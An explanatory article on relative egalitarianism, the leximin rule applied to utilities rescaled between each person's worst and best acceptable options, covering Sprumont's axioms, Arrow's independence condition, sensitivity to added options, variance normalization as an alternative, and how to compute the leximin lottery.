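# Relative egalitarianism: leximin over range-normalized utilities

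## The problem of combining preferences that have no common scale

Relative egalitarianism is a rule for combining several people's preferences into one group ranking. It measures each person's satisfaction on a scale from their worst available outcome to their best, then favours the outcome whose least satisfied person stands highest on their own scale. The rule belongs to social choice theory, the part of economics and philosophy that studies how groups can make decisions based on what their members want. In *On relative egalitarianism* (2012), the economist Yves Sprumont proved that relative egalitarianism is the only rule that satisfies a particular set of five axioms.

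In economics, an aggregation rule takes a set of options and everyone's preferences over them, and returns a single social ranking. What the rule can do depends heavily on what information the preferences contain. A list of who prefers what doesn't show how much anyone cares. There is a standard way to measure how strongly one person prefers some options to others, but it doesn't allow comparisons between people. Relative egalitarianism is one proposal for making those comparisons.

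### Measuring one person's preferences

Suppose Ada likes a concert best, then a film, then a walk. Her ranking doesn't show whether she likes the film almost as much as the concert or barely more than the walk. We can find out by offering her lotteries, which select an option at random with known probabilities. A single option counts as a lottery with probability 1. Ada chooses between the film for certain and a lottery that gives her the concert with probability *p* and the walk otherwise. She will take the lottery if *p* is close to 1 and the film if *p* is close to 0, and she will be indifferent at some value in between. If that value is 0.7, the film is seven tenths of the way up from the walk to the concert.

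John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that this method works for anyone whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions:

- The person can compare any two lotteries.
- The comparisons never run in a circle.
- A middling option is always exactly as good as some mixture of a better one and a worse one.
- Mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into both sides of a comparison does not change which side the person prefers.

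We can assign each option a number so that, of two lotteries, such a person prefers the one with the higher expected value. These numbers are the person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

The numbers are not unique, because if *u* represents Ada's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. Her utilities for the walk, the film and the concert could be 0, 0.7 and 1, or they could be 20, 90 and 120. The zero and the unit are conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. The ratios of differences are the same in both versions. The step from walk to film is 0.7 of the step from walk to concert in each, because *b* drops out of every difference and *a* cancels out of every ratio.

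It is unclear exactly what the lotteries measure, because attitudes to risk differ from intensities of preference, as Maskin (2024) points out in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. Two people might enjoy the film equally and still name different values of *p* because one of them hates gambling. Maskin also doubts that risk attitudes matter morally when the options themselves involve no uncertainty, as with candidates in an election. So "strength of preference" here means strength as shown in choices between gambles, and anyone who wants it to mean intensity of feeling needs a further argument.

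### What happens when one person's unit changes

A second person, Ben, has his own utility with its own arbitrary zero and unit, and nothing in either person's preferences ties his unit to Ada's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls this cardinal measurability with no interpersonal comparability, meaning that we can rescale and shift each person's numbers separately without losing information. We can still meaningfully say that Ada gains more in going from the walk to the film than from the film to the concert, but not that she gains more than Ben does or that he is worse off than she is.

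Two well-known aggregation rules rely on claims of this kind. A utilitarian rule ranks options by the sum of everyone's utilities, and maximin ranks them by the lowest utility anyone gets. For example, suppose Ada and Ben are choosing between a holiday on the coast, which Ada prefers, and one in the mountains, which Ben prefers. Ada's utilities are given first in one unit and then in a unit a tenth the size.

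| | Coast | Mountains | Coast, Ada's numbers × 10 | Mountains, Ada's numbers × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Ben | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Sum | 5 | 7 | 23 | 16 |
| Lowest | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

With the original numbers, the utilitarian rule picks the mountains and maximin picks the coast. After the change of unit, each rule picks the other holiday, even though Ada's and Ben's preferences haven't changed.

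Larger numbers give Ada more influence over a sum but less over a minimum, because maximin depends only on the lowest number. If she could choose her own unit, she would want one that made her numbers large under the sum rule and small under maximin.

Shifting the zero of one person's scale can also change the choice, but only under maximin. If we add 10 to both of Ada's original numbers, she has 12 for the coast and 11 for the mountains. The sums become 15 and 17, so the mountains still win. The lowest numbers become 3 and 6, so maximin switches to the mountains. Summing therefore requires a common unit and maximin requires a way to compare levels, but von Neumann–Morgenstern utility provides neither.

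Where a common scale could come from depends partly on what the numbers are supposed to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparisons between people are hard to justify if welfare is a feeling that each person knows only from the inside. They are easier if it consists of resources, or of the things a person is able to do and be. Another approach, which relative egalitarianism takes, is to build the scale from the preferences themselves, for instance by treating everyone's favourite option as the same level of satisfaction. But a rule that does this conflicts with a condition that social choice theorists long treated as close to mandatory.

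### Arrow's independence condition

Two other conditions are much less controversial. If everyone ranks one option at least as high as another, the Pareto principle requires society to do so too, and to rank it strictly higher if at least one person does. Anonymity requires the social ranking to stay the same if people swap preferences with one another.

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow added the condition of Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, under which society's ranking of *x* against *y* may depend only on how each person ranks *x* against *y*. Majority voting satisfies this condition but does not always produce a ranking. If three voters have the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Arrow's theorem shows that, with more than two options, no aggregation rule can satisfy independence while also handling every possible combination of individual rankings, always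 returning a ranking without cycles, respecting unanimous strict preferences, and avoiding making one person a dictator.

Arrow defended independence partly on the grounds that nobody can observe preferences among options that society cannot choose. Maskin argues that independence rules out spoilers, which seems to me a better reason to accept it.

Maskin's stylized example has three candidates from the 2016 Republican primaries. Trump is the first choice of 40% of voters, Kasich of 35% and Rubio of 25%, and Rubio's supporters all prefer Kasich to Trump. Trump wins if only first choices count, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. Under a rule that satisfies independence, Rubio's position in the rankings cannot change the outcome between Trump and Kasich.

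Arrow's framework used only rankings. Arrow wrote that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). Utilities derived from lotteries hold more information than rankings, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that using them does not avoid Arrow's theorem so long as the utilities of different people remain incomparable.

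The reason is that *a* and *b* can be chosen freely. Suppose Ada's utility for *x* is higher than her utility for *y*. A suitable *a* and *b* will turn those two utilities into any other two numbers in the same order, such as 1 and 0 or 1,000 and 999. So for a single pair of options, the only information left is which one Ada prefers. The strength of her preference appears only when a third option provides another gap for comparison, as the walk did for the film and the concert. Independence forbids a rule from using the third option, so any rule that takes account of strength of preference through this comparison has to weaken independence.

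Maskin shows the same effect using only rankings, with the Borda count, which here gives an option three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. Suppose 45% of voters rank *x* over *z* over *y*, and 55% rank *y* over *x* over *z*. Per hundred voters, *x* gets 245 points and *y* gets 210. If the 45% then move *z* to the bottom, *y* gets 255 points and beats *x*, which still has 245, though no voter has changed their ranking of *x* against *y*. Maskin defends this result on the grounds that the gap between *x* and *y* is probably larger when *z* lies between them. Maskin's proposed replacement for independence lets the social ranking of two options depend also on how many options each person places between them, and is still strict enough to rule out spoilers.

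Sprumont gives a different case, which bears directly on fairness. Two people have opposite preferences over *a* and *b*, the only options available. A rule that treats both people and both options evenly must rank *a* and *b* as tied. Then *c* becomes available. One person ranks the options *a*, *b*, *c* from best to worst, and the other ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. Option *b* is now both people's second choice, whereas *a* is the best for one and the worst for the other. If society values compromise at all, it should now prefer *b* to *a*, but independence would keep them tied.

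A separate question is how far to weaken the condition. The political scientist Gerry Mackie, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that "irrelevant" covers two different things. In ranking Bush against Gore in 2000, it seems right to ignore what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, who wasn't running. It is much less obvious that one should ignore what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was. Sprumont's framework makes roughly this distinction. The social ranking may depend on preferences over all acceptable options, meaning those that are both feasible and ethically admissible, but not on preferences over any others.

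Dropping independence has drawbacks. Under the Borda count, a voter can sometimes help a favourite by falsely ranking its main rival last, because the positions of other options matter. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, write that without independence, comparisons between people can emerge as a by-product of a voting procedure, but the resulting ranking is unlikely to be adequate for judging how well off a society is. They find more meaning in constructions that give the options a richer structure, for example by making uncertainty explicit and requiring society's own preferences to follow expected utility. Relative egalitarianism ranks lotteries, so it makes uncertainty explicit, but Sprumont does not require the social ranking to follow expected utility.

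### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

The best-known result for a society that does follow expected utility comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose that every individual has von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences over lotteries, that society does too, and that society respects the Pareto principle. Then, up to a constant, social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

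*W* = β₁*U*₁ + β₂*U*₂ + … + βₙ*U*ₙ

This conclusion is striking because none of the premises is about adding anything up. A strong enough version of the Pareto principle makes all the weights positive. For a given choice of utility functions, the weights are also unique if, for each individual, there is a pair of lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent but that individual is not.

The weights depend on the choice of utility functions. If *U*₁ is multiplied by 10 and β₁ is divided by 10, the social ranking does not change. According to *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018), Sen made this one of the main objections to reading the theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism, because nobody can determine the weights independently of the utility functions they multiply. Giving everyone equal weight therefore doesn't determine a social ranking until the units of utility are chosen.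 In the holiday example, Ada and Ben go to the mountains under equal weights with one choice of unit and to the coast with the other, and Harsanyi's premises permit both.

Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* shows that one can often identify the utilities and weights uniquely outside the expected-utility framework. Within that framework, someone still has to choose the scale.

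### The rule and its origins

Relative egalitarianism, formally the relative leximin rule, rescales each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility so that their worst option in the acceptable set gets 0 and their best gets 1. It then ranks all options and lotteries by the lowest rescaled utility, breaking ties by the second-lowest, then the third-lowest, and so on.

Sprumont traces the idea's first modern formulation to a paper in bargaining theory, *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975). Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that four axioms pick out a unique solution for two people bargaining, different from the one John Nash had proposed in 1950. Haruo Imai extended their solution to any number of people in 1983. A bargaining solution selects an outcome without ranking the rest. The version that ranks every option for society appeared in Sprumont's 2009 working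 paper, *Relative Egalitarianism and Related Criteria*, and then in the journal article, published online in February 2012 and in print in 2013.

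## Rescaling each person between worst and best outcome

Relative egalitarianism builds its common scale from two points in each person's own preferences: the best option available and the worst. If *u* is any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for a person's preferences, the range-normalized utility of an option *x* is

(*u*(*x*) − *u*(worst)) / (*u*(best) − *u*(worst))

The worst option gets 0, the best gets 1, and every other option or lottery falls between. The arbitrary zero and unit cancel out, so all utility functions that represent the same preferences give the same scores.

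A score of 0.6 means the person is indifferent between getting the option for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of their best option and a 40% chance of their worst. Sprumont defines the scale through such lotteries, so it doesn't require a raw utility function.

The gamble is as old as the theory. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, note that the usual proof that such utilities exist already scores options between 0 and 1 in this way, using two arbitrary options as endpoints. Comparing different people's scores is a further step. Arrow, who disliked the idea of comparing them, credited it in 1951 to the philosopher Abraham Kaplan, and critics have often attacked it.

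Sevilla (2009) points out in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* that reading a score as a level of well-being requires the further premise that people maximize their expected well-being when they choose between gambles. John Broome calls this premise Bernoulli's hypothesis.

### A worked example

Three people have to choose between options A, B and C. The table gives each person's utilities in their own units, followed by the rescaled scores.

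| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 120 | −3 | (1, 1, 0) |
| B | 0 | 20 | −1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| C | 6 | 80 | −1.8 | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) |

For person 2, the range runs from 20 to 120, so C scores (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6. For person 3, it runs from −3 to −1, so C scores (−1.8 + 3)/2 = 0.6. The preferences give no basis for concluding that person 2 has fifty times as much at stake as person 3, or that person 3 is miserable whatever happens. The raw figures might suggest both, but only because of the choice of units.

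After rescaling, A and B each leave someone at 0, while C gives everyone 0.6. Ranking by the lowest score therefore puts C first.

Someone who is indifferent between all the options has a range of zero, so the formula would divide zero by zero. Sprumont gives such a person a score of 1 for everything, so they never reduce the lowest score. If they had 0 for everything instead, every option would have a lowest score of 0 and maximin would rank all the options equally. Leximin would produce the same ranking either way, because a score that is identical for every option doesn't affect its comparisons.

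This creates an odd jump in a person's influence. Someone with even the faintest preference between two options uses the whole scale from 0 to 1, but loses all influence if that preference disappears.

### Which options set the endpoints

Each person's best and worst options come from the acceptable set, which contains the options that are feasible and ethically admissible. Sprumont takes this idea from Dhillon and Mertens's *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), which uses the same scale but adds up the scores. The ethical test is meant to be weak. Sprumont suggests "lawful" as a fair approximation, and says that where to draw the line is a fundamental ethical question that nobody can answer without knowing the options.

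Sprumont gives practical reasons for ignoring preferences over options outside the acceptable set. It would be hard to find out what people think of lotteries over options nobody is considering. And since the framework places no structure on the options, which could be tax codes or holidays, there is no natural reference point outside the set to measure from.

Each acceptable set is also finite, so everyone has a best and a worst option. Fleurbaey and Zuber observe that if the options are amounts of income with no upper limit, and people always want more, then nobody has a best option and the formula has no upper endpoint.

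That leaves open how many decisions a single acceptable set should cover. One possibility is to rescale for each decision, using only the options available at the time. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prove that this leads to cycles. Their paper is mostly about the parallel problem of how to weigh moral theories when you're unsure which is true, but they think the arguments also apply to comparisons between people.

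Relative egalitarianism can produce the same cycle. When only two options are acceptable, everyone who isn't indifferent gives 1 to one of them and 0 to the other. Leximin then picks the option with fewer zeros, which is the one more people prefer. The rule is therefore majority voting between two sure options, so comparing three options a pair at a time can lead from A to B to C and back to A. Putting all three options in one acceptable set removes the cycle, because each voter's scale then stays fixed.

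Dhillon and Mertens instead fix a single set that is "sufficiently encompassing" to contain each person's best and worst alternatives in some universal set, along with the options under consideration. This keeps the endpoints from shifting between decisions, but it makes the choice between, say, two bus routes depend on how people feel about the most extreme things that could lawfully happen to them.

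### How an option that nobody would choose can change the result

Suppose we add option D, with raw utilities (5, 70, −11), to the acceptable set in the worked example. Everyone prefers C to D, so there is no reason to pick D. But D is far worse for person 3 than any of the earlier options, so adding it makes person 3's range five times as wide, from −11 to −1 instead of −3 to −1.

The scores of persons 1 and 2 don't change. Person 3's score rises from 0 to (−3 + 11)/10 = 0.8 for A, and from 0.6 to 0.92 for C. The scores are now (1, 1, 0.8) for A and (0.6, 0.6, 0.92) for C. A's lowest score is 0.8 and C's is still 0.6, so A now ranks above C, even though nobody's preferences between A and C have changed.

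The reversal happens whenever person 3's raw utility for D is −6 or lower. But a D that gave person 3 a utility of −2.5 would have no effect, because −2.5 is within the old range. Sprumont turns this feature into an axiom, Independence of Inessential Expansions.

This gives whoever draws up the list of options a lot of power. Persons 1 and 2 like A best, so they gain from adding an option that person 3 would hate. Person 3 can respond by adding option E, worth (−90, −880, −2), which is also worse than C for everyone but stretches the ranges of persons 1 and 2. The table shows each original option's lowest score in each case.

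| Acceptable options | A | B | C | Top option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | C |
| A, B, C, D | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | A |
| A, B, C, E | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | B |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.92 | C |

Any of the three original options can win, depending on which terrible alternatives people get onto the list. C wins again if the additions widen everyone's range by a similar factor, but nothing guarantees that they will.

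An option that is wonderful for someone instead pushes that person's scores for everything else towards 0, which makes that person more likely to have the lowest score and get priority. So under a rule that prioritizes the lowest score, each person has an incentive to get options that are wonderful for them, and options that are terrible for others, into the acceptable set.

People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. With D on the list, if person 3 reports a utility of −2.5 for D instead of −11, the old scale returns and C wins, which person 3 prefers to A. It seems perverse for a rule that favours the worst-placed person to reward someone for hiding how bad an outcome would be. But according to Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every way of rescaling utilities that respects the Pareto principle and avoids a dictator is vulnerable to lying.

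Arrow thought sensitivity to options like D was a decisive objection. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) recount in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow considered rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adding them up, and called the result "extremely unsatisfactory" because it depends on dominated options. An option is dominated if some other option or lottery is better for at least one person and worse for nobody.

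Gonczarowski and Segev fix this by taking each person's best and worst from the undominated options only. They add up the scores, but one could use the same endpoints with leximin. In the example, person 3's worst undominated option is still A after D is added, so the scale still runs from −3 to −1 and C still ranks first. D gets a score of −4 for person 3. This choice of endpoints violates Independence of Inessential Expansions, because a new option inside everyone's range can dominate an old one and so move an endpoint.

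This repair works for dominated options but is easy to get around. Someone who wants A could propose a version of D with a small bonus for person 1, worth (10.5, 70, −11). This version is person 1's favourite option, so nothing dominates it, and it sets the bottom of person 3's scale. The lowest score is then 0.8 for A and about 0.57 for C, and A wins again.

Sprumont's framework suggests a different reply, that options like D should be excluded. If it would be wrong to do something so bad to person 3, then D is inadmissible and must be removed before anyone's range is measured. This restores C, but the outcome then depends on a dispute about D that the rule can't settle. Persons 1 and 2 will say that D is unpleasant but lawful, and many awful policies would be lawful too. The reply is most convincing if people decide what is admissible before they know how each added option would change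 the result.

A more charitable reading of the reversal is that D shows the gap between A and C to be minor for person 3 compared with how bad things could get, so perhaps society should worry less about it. But D provides this comparison only for person 3. Persons 1 and 2 may also have in mind outcomes that would make their own gaps look minor, but that happen not to be on the list.

### Does everyone's range count the same?

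Even when the acceptable set is uncontroversial, the scale makes the substantial ethical assumption that moving one person from their worst option to their best matters as much as doing so for anyone else. The obvious objection is that some people have much more at stake than others.

Suppose a town has two possible sites for its only ambulance station. With the northern site, Ravi has a slightly longer walk to the shops. With the southern site, Lena, who has a heart condition, will probably die. If these are the only two options and the only two people, Ravi scores 0 with the northern site and 1 with the southern, and Lena's scores are the reverse. The rule ranks the sites as equally good, and it ranks a coin toss between them above either because the toss gives both people 0.5.

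Treating the southern site as inadmissible seems right in this case. But the problem remains in milder cases where every option is admissible, such as when one person would lose a job and the other a parking space. A classic example from Luce and Raiffa, which Fleurbaey and Zuber cite, involves gambles over a single dollar. The scale treats that dollar as equally important to a rich person and a poor one.

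How serious this is depends on the scale's purpose, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish several. Someone might believe that people's ranges really are equal. Or they might accept that the ranges differ, but think it fair to treat them as equal when combining preferences, so that a person with extraordinarily strong desires can't dominate every decision. Or they might think there is no fact about whose range is larger, and use equal ranges as a convention that lets people reach an equitable agreement.

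The ambulance case counts heavily against the first view. Advocates of the scale have more often defended it as fair, as Fleurbaey and Zuber say of Isbell (1959) and Segal (2000). The idea is that everyone should have an equal say, much as each voter has one vote even though some care more about the result. Sprumont similarly presents relative egalitarianism as a fair rule that a benevolent third party might use. This defence isn't open to the charge of false psychology. But someone who supports equal votes can still think an election has gone badly wrong when a barely interested majority outvotes people with a lot to lose, and Lena could reasonably say the same here.

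The other main defence is that preferences provide no better basis for comparing people. Dhillon and Mertens argue that such comparisons must then rest, like Ada's comparison of the film and the concert, on how each person ranks the options against other alternatives. Ravi's preference for the southern site looks trivial to us because we know about walking and dying. If we knew only how Ravi and Lena ranked the two options, we would see two opposite rankings and have no basis for treating them differently.

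A wider set of options lets stakes differ between people, which a narrow set makes equal by construction. Suppose the acceptable set also contained an outcome in which Ravi dies, and Ravi would accept at most a one-in-a-million risk of death to avoid the longer walk. Ravi's score for the northern site would then be 0.999999 rather than 0, and the rule would put the station there.

This is hard to combine with the ethical filter. An acceptable set should exclude arranging Ravi's death for the same reason that it should exclude D. Excluding the horrors stops agenda-setters from exploiting them, but it also removes the comparisons that would show which preferences are trivial. This seems to me a deeper difficulty than the sensitivity to dominated options, because one remedy requires excluding the horrors and the other requires including them.

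Attitudes to risk cause a further problem. Fleurbaey and Zuber consider people whose worst and best outcomes are the same two levels of consumption. At every level in between, a more risk-averse person gets a higher score and so counts as better off, although most of us think of risk aversion as a burden.

The effect on a leximin rule can be large. Suppose two people are dividing 100 coins, and each scores 0 for getting none and 1 for getting all of them. One is risk-neutral, so 25 coins score 0.25. The other is cautious, with a utility that grows as the square root of the number of coins, so 25 coins score 0.5. Their scores are most nearly equal when the risk-neutral person gets about 62 coins and the cautious one gets 38.

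Fleurbaey and Zuber propose instead giving everyone's utility function the same level and slope at the poverty line. This treats risk aversion as a disadvantage throughout. But it only works when each person's outcome is an amount of consumption, so it can't be used to choose between A, B and C.

### Hausman's argument that preferences allow no other scale

Hausman (1995) gives the boldest defence of the 0-to-1 scale, although he thinks the scale gives unacceptable results. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, he asks what would follow if a person's welfare literally consisted in having their preferences satisfied. Preferences are satisfied in this sense when the world is the way the person prefers it to be, whether or not they feel satisfied, so utility is just an index of how high the actual world ranks in their preferences.

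If people have only rankings, we can say that one person is at the top of their ranking and another is at the bottom, but we can't compare two people who are both somewhere in the middle. Counting the options above and below each of them doesn't help, because there are many ways to divide the world into options, and once we include lotteries there are infinitely many on both sides. Even if counting worked, the totals would depend on which options each person happened to have imagined, which has no moral importance.

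Utilities with meaningful differences don't help either if they have no upper or lower limit, because everyone is then infinitely far from both ends. But Hausman argues that if each person's utility is bounded, the only correct method is to set the bottom of each person's ranking to 0 and the top to 1. Philosophers call this the zero–one rule.

This argument uses no premise about fairness. Suppose Ira and Jill each get the outcome they rank lowest. Neither has any satisfied preferences to compare, so anyone who says Jill is worse off than Ira must be judging by something other than preference satisfaction. The same is true if each gets the outcome they rank highest.

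Another way to compare people's welfare would be to use preferences between being Ira in one situation and being Jill in another. Hausman objects that it isn't clear whose preferences these would be. People might prefer to be Jill because she is nobler, which isn't about welfare. And if they prefer to be Jill because they think she is better off, their preference depends on the comparison and can't be what makes it true.

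Hausman argues that the zero–one rule follows from identifying welfare with the satisfaction of preferences, and then uses the rule as an objection to that theory. He says we don't believe that two people at the same point on their scales are always equally well off. Since morality needs comparisons of welfare, and this theory can only supply implausible ones, he concludes that we should reject the theory.

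Sevilla gives a case that supports this conclusion. John and a friend each have the option they would choose over any other, but John is depressed and the friend is happy. According to the zero–one rule, they are equally well off. Sevilla argues that anyone who wants to compare people by their choices alone must say that John's depression makes no difference in itself, even if we could read his mind and be certain of it.

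Hausman's reasoning supports relative egalitarianism less than it may seem to. His scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, and he explicitly distinguishes it from one that runs between the best and worst feasible options. When Ravi gets the northern site, some of Ravi's preferences are still satisfied, because that outcome is close to the top of a full ranking that includes disease, prison and war. So if Hausman's argument works, it supports Lena's complaint against a scale that covers only two options.

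Hausman acknowledges that his scale counts people who are good at imagining bliss as worse off than others in the same circumstances, because they have set the top of their scale higher, and counts people with a vivid sense of how bad things could be as better off. He regards this oddity as one more reason to reject the preference theory.

The philosopher Ruth Weintraub also disputes the argument. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note* (1996), she contends that Hausman doesn't show that the zero–one rule is the only possible way to compare people's utilities. She adds that requiring a tenable theory of welfare to allow ethically acceptable comparisons would also threaten other plausible theories.

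### Variance as a rival scale

Even if we give up on measuring how well off people really are and just want each to have an equal say, it isn't obvious that equal ranges are the way to achieve this. Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that one could just as symmetrically give each person's worst option 0 and make that person's utilities for all the options sum to 1.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think some of these alternatives are better than others. Sen's alternative treats mirror-image preferences differently. Given five options, one person might like one of them and be indifferent between the rest, while another dislikes one and is indifferent between the rest. The gap between the favoured and unfavoured options is then 1 for the first person and only 0.25 for the second. Range normalization makes it 1 for both, which seems fairer.

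However, range normalization ignores how a person's utilities are distributed between the endpoints. Suppose there are 100 options. One person divides them into 50 good ones, which score 1, and 50 bad ones, which score 0. Another scores their favorite option 1, their least favorite 0, and the remaining 98 close to 0.5. In most choices between two options, the first person either has a whole unit at stake or doesn't care, while the second has almost nothing at stake. If society adds up scores, the first person will usually get their way when the two disagree.

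Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in an absolute ban on lying. Value is bounded on this utilitarian theory, and the worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie could save her family by lying. If the two theories are given equal ranges, lying is as bad under the ban as causing ten billion lives of agony is under utilitarianism. So Sophie must tell the truth, and would have to even if her confidence in the ban were only 0.000001%.

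They prefer to equalize the variance of each person's utilities (the average squared distance from that person's mean). In the example with 100 options, this stretches the second person's scale by a factor of about seven relative to the first person's.

They give two arguments that people have an equal say when their utilities have equal variance. One starts from the idea that a completely indifferent person has no say, so we can measure someone's say by how far their utilities are from being all the same. If we treat a person's utilities as coordinates and measure straight-line distance, equal say means equal variance. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, equal say means equal range. They find straight-line distance more natural, but admit that it isn't obviously correct.

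The other argument is based on voting power. Each person should gain the same expected benefit, as they judge it, from a tiny increase in the weight society gives them. Only scaling utilities to equal variance achieves this consistently. If we ignore the size of the benefit and count only the chance of changing the outcome, we should instead equalize the average utility gap between pairs of options. Neither version supports scaling everyone's utilities to the same range.

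These are good reasons to prefer variance if society adds up the results. It's much less clear that they apply to a rule based on the lowest score, because a person's influence then depends on where their scores lie as well as how far apart they are. Equalizing variance fixes only the unit, so to compare levels we also need a common zero. The natural choice is to set everyone's mean to 0, which gives the standard scores used in statistics.

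On that scale, the person who divides options into good and bad still outweighs the others. Suppose this person rejects *x* and accepts *y*, while any number of others, like the second person, slightly prefer *x*, giving it 0.52 and *y* 0.48. In standard scores, the first person has −1 for *x* and 1 for *y*, and the others have about 0.28 and −0.28. The lowest score is −1 for *x* and about −0.28 for *y*, so *y* wins, as it would with equal ranges.

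Normalizing by variance doesn't solve the problem with option D either. If we convert the worked example to standard scores, counting each option equally, C wins at first, with a lowest score of 0.16 against −1.30 for both A and B. Once D is added, A wins, as it did with range normalization, with a lowest score of 0.30 against 0.21 for C.

Variance also depends on how many options there are of each kind. Adding ten near-copies of A would change everyone's mean and variance but barely affect their ranges. To avoid arbitrary counting, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight each option by how likely the decision-maker is to face it, as judged before any evidence comes in. Comparing different people on this scale requires using the same probabilities for everyone, whereas range normalization doesn't need these weights.

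## Ranking outcomes by the worst-off person first

Once everyone has a score between 0 and 1 for each option, relative egalitarianism ranks the options by leximin. Leximin sorts each option's scores from lowest to highest and compares two options at the first place where their lists differ. The option with the higher score there ranks higher. If the lists are identical, the options rank equally.

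In the worked example with three people, C comes first, as before. Sorted from lowest to highest, A's scores are (0, 1, 1) and B's are (0, 0, 1). Both have a lowest score of 0, but the second-lowest is 1 for A and 0 for B, so A comes second.

Maximin compares only the lowest scores, so it ranks A and B equally. It can even rank two options equally when one is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Suppose a variant of C gave person 3 a score of 0.9 and left the other two at 0.6. Maximin ranks the variant equal to C because the lowest score is still 0.6. Leximin ranks the variant higher because its sorted list has a higher score in third place. Leximin always satisfies the Pareto principle, because raising one person's score without lowering anyone else's raises at least one entry in the sorted list and lowers none.

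D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) write in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* that Sen defined leximin in response to the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. They describe it as making a dictator of "the least favoured non-indifferent rank". This rank is a position in the sorted list, and different people can occupy it under different options. In the example, person 3 has the lowest score under A, while persons 1 and 2 tie for the lowest under B.

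The tie-breaks matter most in large groups. If each option is somebody's worst, every option has a lowest score of 0 and maximin can't separate them. Leximin then favours the option with the fewest zeros, so when a large, divided population chooses between single options, relative egalitarianism mostly amounts to counting how many people rank each option last. This is less true of lotteries, because a person scores 0 only if every option that might be drawn is their worst.

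### People who are indifferent between two options

The constant score assigned to a wholly indifferent person never affects the leximin ranking. Suppose two sorted lists first differ at a place where one has *h* and the other has a lower number *l*. If we insert the same score *t* into both lists and sort them again, the list with *h* still has the larger number at the first place where they differ, so it still ranks higher.

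If *t* is no higher than *l*, it goes in before the difference and moves *h* and *l* one place along, so the comparison is still between *h* and *l*. If *t* is higher than *l*, the second list still has *l* at the original place, and the first list now has the smaller of *h* and *t*, both of which are higher than *l*. The same option wins in both cases.

The proof works for anyone who has the same score under the two options being compared, even if they care a lot about other options. Under maximin, however, such a person's score can affect the ranking. Endriss (2010) shows this in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* with the utilities (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5). Maximin ranks them equally because the lowest number in both is 1. If the first person has 10 more in each case, the lists become (11, 7, 8) and (11, 3, 5), and maximin ranks the first higher because its lowest number is 7 rather than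 3, even though nothing has changed for the two people with a stake in the choice. Sprumont's Separability axiom excludes this kind of dependence.

### Finding the best lottery

No lottery over A, B and C gives everyone more than 0.6. The average of person 1's and person 3's scores is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C, so no lottery can bring that average above 0.6. The lowest score can't exceed that average, so it can't exceed 0.6 either. Any lottery that might select A or B does worse than C.

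In other cases the best choice is a mixture. A person's score for a lottery is the sum of their scores for the options, each multiplied by its probability. This makes finding the highest possible minimum a linear programme, which means maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. Computers solve such problems quickly. The usual procedure for leximin solves several in a row:

1. Find the highest level that everyone can reach at once.
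2. Identify the people who can't go above that level unless someone else falls below it, and fix their scores there.
3. Find the highest level that everyone else can reach, and repeat until every score is fixed.

Here is a small case to work by hand.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| H | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under every option, the scores of persons 1 and 2 add up to 1, so the lowest score can't be higher than 0.5. A coin toss between F and G reaches this level, with scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0.7). A lottery that gives F and G a probability of 5/14 each and H a probability of 2/7 also reaches it, with everyone at exactly 0.5. A computer could return either lottery for the first step. If it returned the one that includes H, person 3 would appear unable to score above 0.5.

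Gangam, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Equitable Core Imputations for Max-Flow, MST and b-Matching Games*, describe a way to tell who is really stuck. Every linear programme has a twin, called its dual, which here assigns each person a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. If someone's weight is positive, that person is at the minimum in every solution, so it is safe to fix their score. In this case, the weights are 1/2 for persons 1 and 2 and 0 for person 3. (Averaging persons 1 and 3 in the proof about C was an application of the same idea.)

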